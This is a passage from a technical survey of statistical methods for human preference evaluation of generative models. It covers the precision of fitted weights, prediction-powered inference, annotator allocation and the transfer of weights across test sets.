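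Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated the size of this effect in ratings of machine translations from 2016 to 2019. They calculated that about 300 ratings from a hypothetical annotator who gives each translation exactly its average human score would be as useful for comparing two systems as 600 ordinary ratings. Removing all disagreement about individual translations would therefore only halve the number of ratings needed. The rest of the uncertainty comes from differences between the translations, which matters when developers decide how to divide votes between pairs and annotators.

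Pairs from the same prompt are also correlated. Each system's output appears in several of them, and a judge model that misreads the prompt may get them all wrong. When there are many votes per prompt, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. WorldJen's held-out set had 1,043 votes on 20 prompts (about 52 per prompt). If ρ were only 0.05, these votes would carry as much information as about 290 independent ones, and the interval around the 62.6% accuracy would widen from about ±3 points to ±5.5.

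A developer who does not know ρ can estimate the uncertainty in both the accuracy and the weights by resampling whole prompts. With 20 prompts, each resample leaves out 36% of them on average. Resampling individual votes would understate the uncertainty, because with about 50 votes per prompt, almost every resample would contain all 20 prompts.

### The error of a fitted weight

The fit chooses the weights with the lowest total penalty. If the penalty rises steeply when a weight moves away from its best value, the votes determine that weight precisely. For a single criterion, each vote adds p(1 − p)x² to the steepness, where x is the score difference and p is the predicted probability. Near even odds, p(1 − p) is about 0.25. If the developer standardizes the score differences so that x² averages 1, n votes give a total steepness of about 0.25n. The standard error of the weight is one divided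 by the square root of this total, or about 2/√n.

With several criteria, the votes provide information about one weight only through the part of its score difference that the other criteria do not predict. If R² is the share that they do predict, the standard error is approximately

√(1 / (0.25 · n · (1 − R²))).

With 500 independent votes, the standard error of a criterion's fitted weight is 0.09 when the other criteria explain none of that criterion's variance (R² = 0) and 0.18 when they explain 75% of it (R² = 0.75). Estimating the weight with the same precision takes four times as many votes in the second case.

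Suppose a criterion's fitted weight is 0.3, so that a lead of one standard deviation wins about 57% of votes. The 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.12 to 0.48 when R² is 0, and from about −0.05 to 0.65 when R² is 0.75. In the second case, the developer cannot tell whether the criterion helps. Both intervals should be wider if the 500 votes come from only a few prompts.

When two criteria overlap, the votes can determine the sum of their weights much more precisely than the difference. For example, if the criteria have a correlation of 0.87 (an R² of 0.75), 500 votes give a standard error of 0.09 for the sum and 0.35 for the difference. Predictions depend mostly on the sum when the two criteria usually favour the same output, so the fitted score can predict well even if the votes hardly show which criterion people cared about.

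### Ridge penalties and sign constraints

A ridge penalty mostly shrinks the combinations of weights that the votes leave uncertain. With these two criteria, 500 votes and a penalty of 10 times the sum of the squared weights, the sum of the weights shrinks by about 8% and their difference by about 54%. If the fit without a penalty gives weights of 0.5 and −0.1, the ridge fit gives about 0.32 and 0.05. The penalty brings the weights of overlapping criteria closer together, which can hide a real difference in how much they matter.

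If negative weights are banned and there is no ridge penalty, the same votes give weights of about 0.41 and 0. The first weight now also covers the small contribution that the second criterion made to the prediction. Such zeros can easily arise by chance. Suppose both criteria have a true weight of 0.2. With a standard error of 0.18, each has a 13% chance of a negative estimate, so about one calibration set in four would give a zero to one of two equally important criteria. A new set of votes might give the zero to the other one. WorldJen's five zero weights could have arisen this way.

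### Why equal weights predict well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that sums with equal weights often predict about as well as sums with fitted weights, and sometimes better. The developer still has to choose relevant criteria and know whether a higher score on each is good or bad.

Suppose people's true weights on two standardized criteria are 0.4 and 0.2, and the criteria have a correlation of 0.5. The correctly weighted score and the equal-weight score then have a correlation of 0.98. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, the two scores pick different winners on about 6% of pairs. On these pairs, the correct score rates the two outputs almost equally, and its choice wins only about 52% of votes. Using the correct weights instead of equal ones therefore raises accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage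 points, from roughly 60%. A developer would need more than 100,000 pairs to detect this gain reliably.

Real fitted weights also contain random error. In this example, weights fitted without a penalty to fewer than about 400 independent votes would on average predict new votes worse than equal weights, even though one criterion matters twice as much as the other. The error grows with the number of weights. With 16 criteria, and an equal-weight score just as close to the correct one as in this example, the break-even point would be about 6,000 votes. A ridge penalty can lower the break-even point, partly by bringing the weights closer together.

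Equal weights do worse when the criteria conflict. If the correlation between the two criteria is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the two scores pick different winners on about 17% of pairs. Equal weights can also fail badly if one criterion is irrelevant to people, or if its scores vary so much more than the others' that it dominates the sum. Developers who expect trade-offs between criteria have the most to gain from fitting, if the calibration set contains enough pairs with those trade-offs.

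### Why weights change when tastes do not

Even with unlimited votes, fitted weights can differ between two test sets judged by the same people. Suppose people's liking for an output is a + b, where a is how well it follows the prompt and b is how smooth the motion is. The developer scores only a. Within a given test set, b can be written as

b = δa + e,

where δ is how much b changes on average when a rises by one, and e is the rest of b, which is unrelated to a. People's liking is then (1 + δ)a + e, so the best weight on a is 1 + δ.

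One test set might compare old systems with new ones that are better at both adherence and smoothness. If smoothness rises by 0.8 for each extra point of adherence, the fitted weight on adherence is 1.8. Another test set might compare strong systems, where those that attempt more of the requested action produce slightly less smooth motion. If smoothness falls by 0.2 per point, the fitted weight is 0.8. The weights differ even though people value adherence and smoothness exactly as before in both test sets.

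Each weight gives the best predictions on its own test set but would be wrong for the other set. In a logistic fit, both weights are somewhat smaller, because the unscored rest of b makes votes less predictable from a. If the standard deviation of e is 1, they shrink by about 14%, to roughly 1.55 and 0.69.

Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer also scores a third criterion, colour, which matters as much to people as adherence and is unrelated to it. If smoothness rises with adherence in one test set and with colour in the other, by 0.8 per point in each case, the fitted weights on adherence and colour are 1.8 and 1 in the first set and 1 and 1.8 in the second. The developer would conclude that adherence matters more in the first set and colour in the second.

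Length often plays this role in judgments of text. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that removes the influence of length from a judge model's verdicts. The method helped on LLMBar, a test set labeled by people who did not share the judge's preference for longer answers. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores. There the method made the judge worse at finding the best summaries, lowering its score from 0.52 to 0.43, though on only 20 articles. People may have valued the content of the longer summaries rather than their length, but removing the influence of length also removed information about quality.

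The precision of a fitted weight also depends on how much the criterion varies in the test set. If the score differences on smoothness have a standard deviation of one point, 500 votes give a standard error of about 0.09 for the weight per point. If nearly every output is smooth and the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the standard error rises to about 0.45.

Random errors in the scores make this worse because they pull the weight towards zero. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 points reduce the weight by about half when true smoothness also has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but by only 4% when it has a standard deviation of one point. The developer may then conclude that smoothness hardly matters and fail to penalize the next system that produces jerky motion.

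### Correcting a win rate instead of the weights

A developer who only wants to know which of two systems people prefer does not need the correct weights. Human votes can give an unbiased estimate of the win rate, but a small sample may still put the wrong system ahead. If people prefer system X in 52% of comparisons, 200 votes will put it behind about 29% of the time. Given enough pairs, a proxy will almost always put X ahead if it understates X's win rate by one point, and behind if it understates it by three.

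Wei and Jia measured this trade-off on 1,324 pairs of translation systems. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, ranked 10.2% of the pairs differently from the human ratings. They estimated that it would still be wrong in 8.6% of pairs with unlimited translations and noise-free human results, so running it on more text would hardly help. Even so, it was about as accurate as 600 human ratings per system. Detecting a one-point difference on the 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from a perfect annotator, and the top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were less than three points apart. Wei and Jia treated crowdworkers' average ratings as the truth, although professional linguists sometimes rank systems differently.

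Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources by correcting the proxy's win rate with a small set of human votes, and show how precise the result is. If the proxy judges N pairs, and people and the proxy both judge another n pairs from the same source, the standard error of the corrected win rate is

√(s_d² / n + s_f² / N).

To calculate it, the developer records each choice as 1 for X and 0 for Y. The variance of the proxy's choices is s_f², and s_d² is the variance of the difference between the proxy's choice and the human's.

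Suppose the proxy prefers X in 60% of 5,000 pairs, and on another 200 pairs, which people also judged, its win rate for X is five points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 55%. If the proxy and people disagree on 15% of the 200 pairs, the variance of the difference between their choices, s_d², is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human votes alone. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the developer would do better to use the human votes alone.

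In this example, the proxy must match about 76% of single votes for the correction to help. WorldJen's fitted score matched 62.6%, and the judge model for figures in ReFigBench matched 72.4%. Proxies like these would make the estimate less precise, because the correction adds more random error than the large set of proxy judgments removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by reducing the proxy's influence when it predicts votes poorly. Their estimate is

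human win rate + t × (proxy's win rate on the large set − proxy's win rate on the small set).

Setting t to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human votes. The best value of t is the covariance between the human and proxy choices, divided by the product of (1 + n/N) and the variance of the proxy's choices. The developer can estimate this value from the data.

Suppose that on the small set people prefer X in 57% of pairs and the proxy picks X in 62%. On the large set the proxy picks X in 60%, which suggests the small set happened to contain pairs that favour X. The original method lowers the human figure by the full two points, to 55%. With 70% agreement, the best t is about 0.38, so the tuned method lowers the human figure by less than one point, to about 56.2%.

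| | Human votes alone | Proxy with 70% agreement | Proxy with 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error with 200 votes, original method | 3.5 points | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error with 200 votes, tuned method | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Votes needed for a standard error of 2.5 points, tuned method | 396 | 340 | 211 |

With the best t and large samples, the tuned method is at least as precise as the human votes alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels a study needs. When the proxy carries no information, these formulas reduce to the usual ones for human labels alone.

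Disagreement between people limits how much even an ideal proxy can reduce the number of human votes needed. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and a proxy always picks the more popular output. It will still mispredict about 30% of individual votes. If the first output is the more popular one in half the pairs, the tuned method makes 200 votes only about as informative as 238 votes without the proxy.

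Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, found savings of a similar size on real votes. They took about 16,000 comparisons of 20 language models from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o-mini judge all of them. They then treated only a few of the human votes as available. They corrected the total penalty in the Bradley–Terry fit, rather than a single win rate, by adding the penalty from GPT-4o-mini's choices on the large set and subtracting the corresponding penalty on the small set. This made the human votes worth 20% to 25% more than on their own. With other judge models, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

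The same correction works for other logistic regressions, including the one that produces criterion weights. A separate judge model could choose a winner for thousands of extra pairs, and the human votes would be used to correct its bias. But if this made the existing votes as informative as 30% more votes, the standard errors of the weights would fall by only about 12%. The weights would still depend on the test set in the ways described above.

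### When the correction is valid

The human-judged pairs must be representative of the pairs that the proxy judges. If people vote only on short clips, the correction may be wrong for long ones. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the intervals may then be invalid, and offer a version of the method that adjusts for known differences in the kinds of input.

The correction also requires a proxy that does not depend on the votes used to correct it. A developer who fits weights to 200 votes and then measures the score's errors on the same 200 will underestimate those errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The developer could fit on half the votes and correct with the other half, but both steps would then have less data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead divide the votes into several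 parts and refit the proxy with each part left out in turn. Every vote then helps correct predictions from a fit that did not use it. They found this consistently more precise than a single split.

A newly released system may have no human votes. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) handles this case by comparing earlier systems' win rates according to Arena's reward model with their win rates according to people, then using the gaps to set an interval for the new system's human win rate. The paper tests the method on 73 models. The method assumes that the new system is like a random draw from the same group as the earlier ones. If developers have since learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates, its past errors won't predict its error on the new system well.

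### Fitting scores to a human ranking

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to change the scores of individual items. The method first combines people's pairwise judgments into one ranking, giving more influence to annotators whose choices are more consistent with the shared ranking. It then changes the automatic scores as little as possible to make them follow that ranking. If people rank three essays from worst to best as A, B, C and the automatic scores are 3.0, 4.0 and 3.4, the method leaves A at 3.0 and gives B and C their average, 3.7.

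Xie and colleagues prove that, with a certain probability, the adjusted scores are closer to the truth than the original ones. Their proof assumes that each item has one true score and that annotators differ only in how reliably they perceive it. These assumptions are plausible for the reading difficulty of a text, one of their test cases, but less so for preferences, because someone who votes against the majority may simply have different taste.

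The proof also requires people's combined judgments to put every item in the correct order. For the 490 documents in the reading test, those judgments would have to be right on all 119,805 pairs. The best human ranking was far from this, with a Kendall's τ of 0.375 against the true reading levels.

The adjustment still reduced the mean squared error of the automatic scores from 29.0 to about 8, but the human comparisons alone gave an error of 7.8 to 9.0, depending on how Xie and colleagues combined them. The order of the documents improved much less. τ rose from 0.399 to 0.410 with the best way of combining the judgments and fell to 0.373 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The method also needs human comparisons of the items it adjusts, so it cannot replace a proxy that has to score new outputs before anyone has judged them.

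## How many annotators each pair needs

A developer with a budget for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 pairs or five votes on each of 200. Collecting five votes per pair makes each verdict more reliable but covers fewer pairs. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### A reliable label for each pair

Developers test a judge model by scoring each of its choices as right or wrong, so every pair in the test set needs a reliable label. They often use the majority choice of an odd-numbered panel of annotators. Suppose 70% of people prefer output A, and annotators are drawn independently from that population. A panel of three chooses A if all three vote for it (probability 0.7³) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The total probability is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%.

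| Share of people who prefer A | 1 vote picks A | Majority of 3 picks A | Majority of 5 picks A | Majority of 7 picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 61% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% |

Using three annotators instead of one raises the chance that the majority vote gives the right label by almost ten percentage points when 80% of people prefer the same item, but by only two or three when 55% do. Getting a 55–45 pair right 90% of the time would take about 160 annotators. A wrong label on such a pair also matters less, because nearly half of people would agree with it.

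The split within the panel shows how far to trust the label. If annotators' preferences split 70–30 on every pair, and the developer does not know beforehand which output is more popular, a unanimous panel of three is right about 93% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single vote, because two of the three votes cancel out. The third vote cannot change the label when the first two agree, so a developer who asks for it only after a split gets the same labels with an average of 2.4 votes per pair.

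Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, used three-vote majorities to check an automatically built test set for judge models. They had instructed AI agents to serve simulated customers well or badly, and labelled each pair of conversations according to those instructions. Six annotators, in two panels of three, judged 150 pairs. The automatic labels matched the majority on 73.3% of them, and on 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed an automatic filter. Some of the remaining mismatches are probably the panels' errors. If 70% of annotators would prefer one output in a pair, a label naming that output would match a three-vote majority only 78% of the time.

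### An average over many pairs

A system's win rate and a proxy's accuracy are both averages over pairs, so a reliable label on each pair matters less. With n pairs and k votes on each, the variance of the average is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) / n.

The between-pair variance, σ_b², measures how much the true result differs from pair to pair, and the within-pair variance, σ_w², measures how much votes on the same pair differ. More votes per pair reduce only the within-pair term, while more pairs reduce both terms.

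If preparing a pair costs c_p and each vote costs c_v, the total cost is n(c_p + k·c_v). A budget of C therefore pays for C / (c_p + k·c_v) pairs, and the variance becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/k) · (c_p + k·c_v) / C.

When multiplied out, this has only two terms that depend on k. One is proportional to k·σ_b²·c_v, which rises with k, and the other to σ_w²·c_p/k, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

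k* = √((c_p / c_v) · (σ_w² / σ_b²)).

In the earlier example, 90% of people agree with the proxy's choice on half of the pairs, and 50% agree on the other half. The between-pair variance is 0.04 and the average within-pair variance is 0.17. If preparing a pair costs as much as one vote, the best number of votes per pair is about two. If it costs ten times as much, the best number is six or seven. If it costs nothing, the formula gives zero, so the developer should collect one vote per pair, the minimum. In this example, one vote is still best if preparing a pair costs less than about half as much as a vote.

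If additional pairs are free, one vote on each of 1,000 pairs gives a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for five votes on each of 200 pairs.

Each new pair requires generating the outputs and scoring them on each criterion. In WorldJen, the judge model answered about 157 questions per clip. Collecting another vote on the same pair takes more annotator time, because every annotator has to watch the clips.

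The allocation rule divides a budget but does not set its size. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend using simulations to estimate how many judgments are needed. The developer assumes a true preference, draws many artificial samples of a given size, runs the planned significance test on each, and counts how often the test detects the preference. If 65% of people prefer one system and each person gives a single verdict, the test detects the preference more than 80% of the time with 100 people and about 30% of the time with 25. If only 55% prefer it, the developer would need about 780 people to detect the preference 80% of the time.

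Small samples also exaggerate the preferences they detect. With 25 people, a result is statistically significant only if at least 18 choose the same system. If 65% of people truly prefer the better system, any significant result in its favour will therefore overestimate that share, at 72% or more. The language models that Card and colleagues studied are out of date, but the calculation works for any two systems.

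### The number of different annotators

These calculations assume that every vote comes from a different person. Each annotator usually judges many pairs, though, and may consistently favour one system's style. Suppose system X's win rate varies between annotators with a standard deviation of ten points. With three annotators, the standard error of the estimated population win rate is at least 5.8 points, however many pairs they judge. With 60 annotators, this minimum falls to 1.3 points.

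Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured what happens when researchers ignore such differences. They took 100 news articles with five summaries each, one written by a person and four by now-outdated systems. They split the articles into 20 blocks and gave each block to three new annotators, who judged how coherent or repetitive the summaries were. They used the judgments to estimate how much annotators and articles vary, then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good.

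With three judgments per summary but only three annotators in total, standard significance tests falsely found a difference in about 40% of the simulated studies instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high. Steen and Markert recommend either a statistical model that includes each annotator's tendencies or a design that lets the researcher average judgments within independent groups. Only 26 of the 95 human evaluations they surveyed fully described how the judgments were divided among annotators.

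In another simulation, they compared two designs with the same total number of judgments. Several annotators judged each summary in the first design, while in the second only one annotator judged each summary and every annotator had different articles. The second design was always better at detecting differences between systems. This fits the allocation rule, because the articles and summaries already existed and cost nothing extra.

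System scores were consistent even though annotators agreed only weakly on individual summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.43, depending on the quality judged and the method. When Steen and Markert split the judgments into two halves with no annotators or articles in common, the system scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. But a high correlation is fairly easy to reach with only five systems, some far apart in quality.

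This problem affects WorldJen's human ranking more, because three people cast most of the votes. The uncertainty reported for its human ratings does not show how much those ratings would change with different annotators.

### The share of people who prefer each output

A developer may also want to know whether 57% or 90% of people prefer an output, for example to check a proxy's predicted probability on each pair. This takes many more votes per pair. Suppose 70% of people prefer A on every pair and a proxy correctly predicts 70%. With five votes per pair, the share of votes for A will differ from the prediction by 17 points on average. The average gap is about seven points with 25 votes and four with 100. If the developer only needs to check calibration across a large group of pairs, one vote per pair is enough, because these errors average out.

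Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied a similar problem with ratings on a scale. They fitted a simulator to two datasets with five ratings per item, one about offensive tweets and one about toxic comments. They then simulated two models, one with ratings from the same distribution as the human ratings and one with slightly distorted ratings, so the first was always better.

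With a total of 2,500 ratings, the best split between items and ratings per item depended on the metric used to compare the models. When the metric was the average distance between a model's mean rating and the human mean, fewer items with more ratings each made the difference between models clearer. When it was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human mean, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. A small error in the human mean affects every distance, but often doesn't change which model is closer.

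Homan and colleagues found that the distance-based comparison needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance with 1,000 items, and they suggest that as many as 100 could be worthwhile. These numbers do not apply directly to pairwise votes. The simulated models gave as many ratings per item as people did, so extra ratings also reduced the noise in the models' results. Homan and colleagues also had to assume a distribution for the ratings of a single item, because five ratings are too few to show it.

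### The agreement ceiling

Several votes on the same pair also help to estimate the agreement ceiling. Let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular output, and let m be q − ½. The best proxy always picks that output and matches a single vote with probability ½ + m. Two annotators drawn at random agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + 2m².

The agreement rate therefore gives the average of m², but the ceiling depends on the average of m. For the same average of m², the average of m can vary with how disagreement is spread over the pairs.

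In WorldJen, two annotators agreed 66.9% of the time, which implies an average m² of 0.0845 if the annotators were interchangeable. The ceiling is highest, at 79%, if people are split in the same proportion on every pair, so that m is always √0.0845, or 0.29. It is lowest, at 67%, if everyone agrees on 34% of the pairs and people are evenly split on the rest, because the best proxy is right on all of the first group and half of the second. This lower ceiling equals the agreement rate. WorldJen's fitted score, at 62.6%, was about 4 to 17 points below the ceiling. This range is approximate because a few people cast most of the votes.

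Three votes per pair do not narrow this range, because the agreement rate already determines the share of unanimous panels. With four votes, 16% of pairs would split two-to-two in the first case and 25% in the second. Larger panels on a subset of pairs, such as the 20 listeners that Huo and colleagues used, show the pattern more clearly.

The average size of the majority is too high to use as the ceiling. If people are evenly split on every pair, the majority in a panel of three still contains 75% of the votes on average, but no proxy can match more than half of all votes.

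### Single votes and majority labels

A developer can make a proxy look more accurate by checking it against majorities instead of single votes. On pairs where annotators split 70–30, the best possible proxy matches 70% of single votes and 78% of three-vote majorities. With WorldJen's agreement rate, it would match between 67% and 89% of three-vote majorities.

Fitting to majority votes instead of single votes also makes the weights larger. If the weighted sum of the score differences is 0.3, the model predicts that 57% of votes will go to A. A majority of three independent votes then chooses A about 61% of the time, which corresponds to a weighted sum of 0.45. Weights that predict these majorities must therefore be about 1.5 times as large as weights that predict single votes. For majorities of five, the factor is about 1.9.

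Majority voting increases the fitted weights less when annotators respond to qualities that the criteria do not measure. If all annotators agree on every pair but the scores capture only some of their reasons, the majority matches any single vote, so both give the same fitted weights. Using three-vote majorities instead of single votes will usually multiply the weights by between 1 and about 1.5.

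All the weights grow by roughly the same factor, so the predicted winners hardly change. But the predicted probabilities now describe panels instead of individuals, so a developer who reads the 61% as the share of people who prefer A will overestimate the preference. Raw weights fitted to majorities may also look larger than weights from another dataset only because those were fitted to single votes.

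Majority labels also discard information, because a three-to-zero vote counts the same as a two-to-one vote. For nearly even pairs, if the votes are independent given the scores, the majority of three votes has 75% as much information about the weights as the separate votes, which makes the standard errors of the weights about 15% larger. A developer who has the separate votes should fit the weights to those and allow for the correlation between votes on the same pair.

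### Testing a proxy as one more annotator

Repeated votes can also be used to test whether a judge model could replace a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues introduced the alternative annotator test for this in 2025. It holds out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that annotator does, with a small allowance in the model's favour. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to judge all the items, which is rare when many annotators contribute a few judgments each.

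*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human votes for each, and replaces one of those votes with the model's choice. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha.

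WorldJen's agreement rate of 66.9% gives an alpha of about 0.34 if both answers are equally common. If the fitted score, which matched 62.6% of votes, replaced one member of each three-person panel, two of the three pairs of votes would include the score's choice, so average agreement would fall to 64.0% and alpha to 0.28. The drop of 0.057 is only slightly below the allowance of 0.066, so the score would rarely pass a test on a few hundred pairs.

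Omar and colleagues advise using at least 100 items. In simulations with four possible labels and a model more accurate than the human annotators, the test accepted the model 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. With two labels, as in a choice between A and B, it accepted the model only 82% of the time even with 200 items. Pairwise judgments without ties therefore need more than the recommended minimum. Omar and colleagues also varied the panel size from three to seven annotators. Larger panels helped little, and panels of three used annotations most efficiently.

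They also recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The allowance grows with human disagreement, and a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, and one video dataset had an alpha of 0.04.

The advice on votes per item differs because the studies estimate different things:

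| Study | What the researcher wants to know | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steen and Markert | Which system is better on average | One judgment per summary, from many annotators | New articles reduce more of the uncertainty than repeated judgments |
| Card and colleagues | Whether a difference between two systems is real | Choose the sample size by simulation | The required size depends on how large the difference is |
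| Homan and colleagues | How close a model comes to people's mean rating | At least 25 ratings per item with 1,000 items | Errors in the mean affect every item's result |
| Omar and colleagues | Whether a model can replace one annotator | At least three votes per item and 100 items | The test compares people with each other as well as with the model |

A developer with more than one of these aims can collect single votes on most pairs and several votes on a random subset.

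### Split votes and differences of taste

Annotators may disagree because they are careless or unsure, or because they want different things. Asking the same person to judge the same pair twice helps distinguish these causes.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a check for a task that does not suit panels. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own earlier questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when slightly better. With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to a tie, because participants could also answer "about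 the same".

The paper's fitted score predicted 72.8% of clear preferences from people whose votes were not used to fit it. The paper describes this as approaching the 73.9% consistency rate, but that rate is not a ceiling on accuracy. If a person's two answers about the same pair are independent draws with the same probabilities, the formula for two annotators also applies to them. Ignoring ties, this rate then implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%, so the score may have considerable room to improve.

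In WorldJen, a co-author who repeated the task made the same choice 89.7% of the time, but different annotators agreed with each other much less often. If the other annotators were equally consistent, most of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. This evidence is limited because only one person repeated the task, and that person may have remembered some clips.

When such differences exist, larger panels make the labels more consistent but hide the minority's preferences. Suppose 60% of people always prefer detailed answers and 40% always prefer concise ones. The majority vote of a three-person panel favours the detailed answer 65% of the time, and that of a 101-person panel does so 98% of the time. A proxy that always picks the detailed answer will match the larger panel's label almost every time, but it will be wrong for the same 40% of people. To detect this, the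 developer has to record who cast each vote and check whether the same people keep voting for the same kind of output.

Omar and colleagues found a possible case in DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when votes were drawn from all annotators. When the researchers repeated it within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, whose alpha was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for all annotators together. This result needs to be confirmed with more annotators, because the group had only 22 members and running 13 tests gives a model more chances to fail by chance.

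## Whether fitted weights hold on another test set

Developers usually fit weights to score models nobody has voted on yet, often with new prompts and for a different audience. Weights can change a lot between two test sets and still predict almost the same winners. A single wrong weight can also make predictions unreliable for one kind of prompt while barely changing overall accuracy. The change in the weights and the accuracy lost by reusing the old ones are therefore worth measuring separately.

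### Errors too rare to get a weight

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated which errors lower people's overall scores. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, factual mistakes or refusing a reasonable request.

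The researchers then fitted the overall scores to the errors with a lasso, a linear regression that penalizes each weight in proportion to its absolute size and sets small weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight is the number of points that an error takes off the score. Six of the ten errors got a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, and factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. Hosking and colleagues note that the errors with zero weight were also the rarest, at under 1% of the texts.

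The penalty makes this almost inevitable. Suppose an error occurs in a share r of texts, lowers the score by δ points, and is unrelated to the other errors. The usual form of the lasso gives it a weight of

δ − α / (r(1 − r)),

or zero if the result is negative. Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01. For an error in 6% of texts, about the rate of factual errors, the penalty subtracts 0.18 points. For an error in 1% of texts, it subtracts a full point. Annotators found harmful content in about 0.3% of texts, or two or three of the 900. There the penalty subtracts 3.6 points on a scale that spans only four, so harmful content would get a weight of zero almost regardless of how much people minded it. Without the penalty it would get a weight, but one that depended on two or three texts.

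The choice of systems matters for the same reason. Refusals occurred in about 3% of the texts from three of the models, 0.3% of those from the fourth, MPT 30B, and none of the human texts. If the study had compared only MPT 30B with the human writers, the weight for refusal would have been zero instead of the largest. When Hosking and colleagues refitted the weights with each error type left out in turn, the other weights changed little, but every refit used the same systems and prompts.

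Factual errors may have received a small weight because annotators missed many of them, not because the errors were rare. In a second experiment, the researchers checked a sample of new outputs themselves and found factual errors in 20.3% of the ordinary ones, where crowdworkers had reported 4.3%. For outputs from models told to sound assertive, the researchers found errors in 24.6% and the crowdworkers in 2.2%. Annotators can't lower a score for an error they overlook, and missed errors in the labels also weaken the link between factual errors and the overall score. The small weight therefore doesn't show that people care little about truth, and annotators who knew the subject might well produce a larger one.

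*Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring several dimensions separately made language models better judges of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' evaluations.

### The same method on seven datasets

Hosking and colleagues chose their ten errors in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, extracted the criteria from the outputs in seven datasets. For each pair of answers, their method, WIMHF, converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.

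To find out what a feature means, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs with large values of it and ask for a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its values. They fit a logistic regression of the votes on the feature and the difference in length, and report how much the predicted win rate changes when the feature favours one answer instead of the other, at equal length.

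| Dataset | What people compared | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Other users' comments on a post | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Chatbot Arena | Two models' answers to a visitor's prompt | Refusing the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | An AI assistant's answers | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| PRISM | Answers from 21 models, often on contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
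| Community Alignment | Four answers from one model | Prose instead of a list | −48 | 16% |

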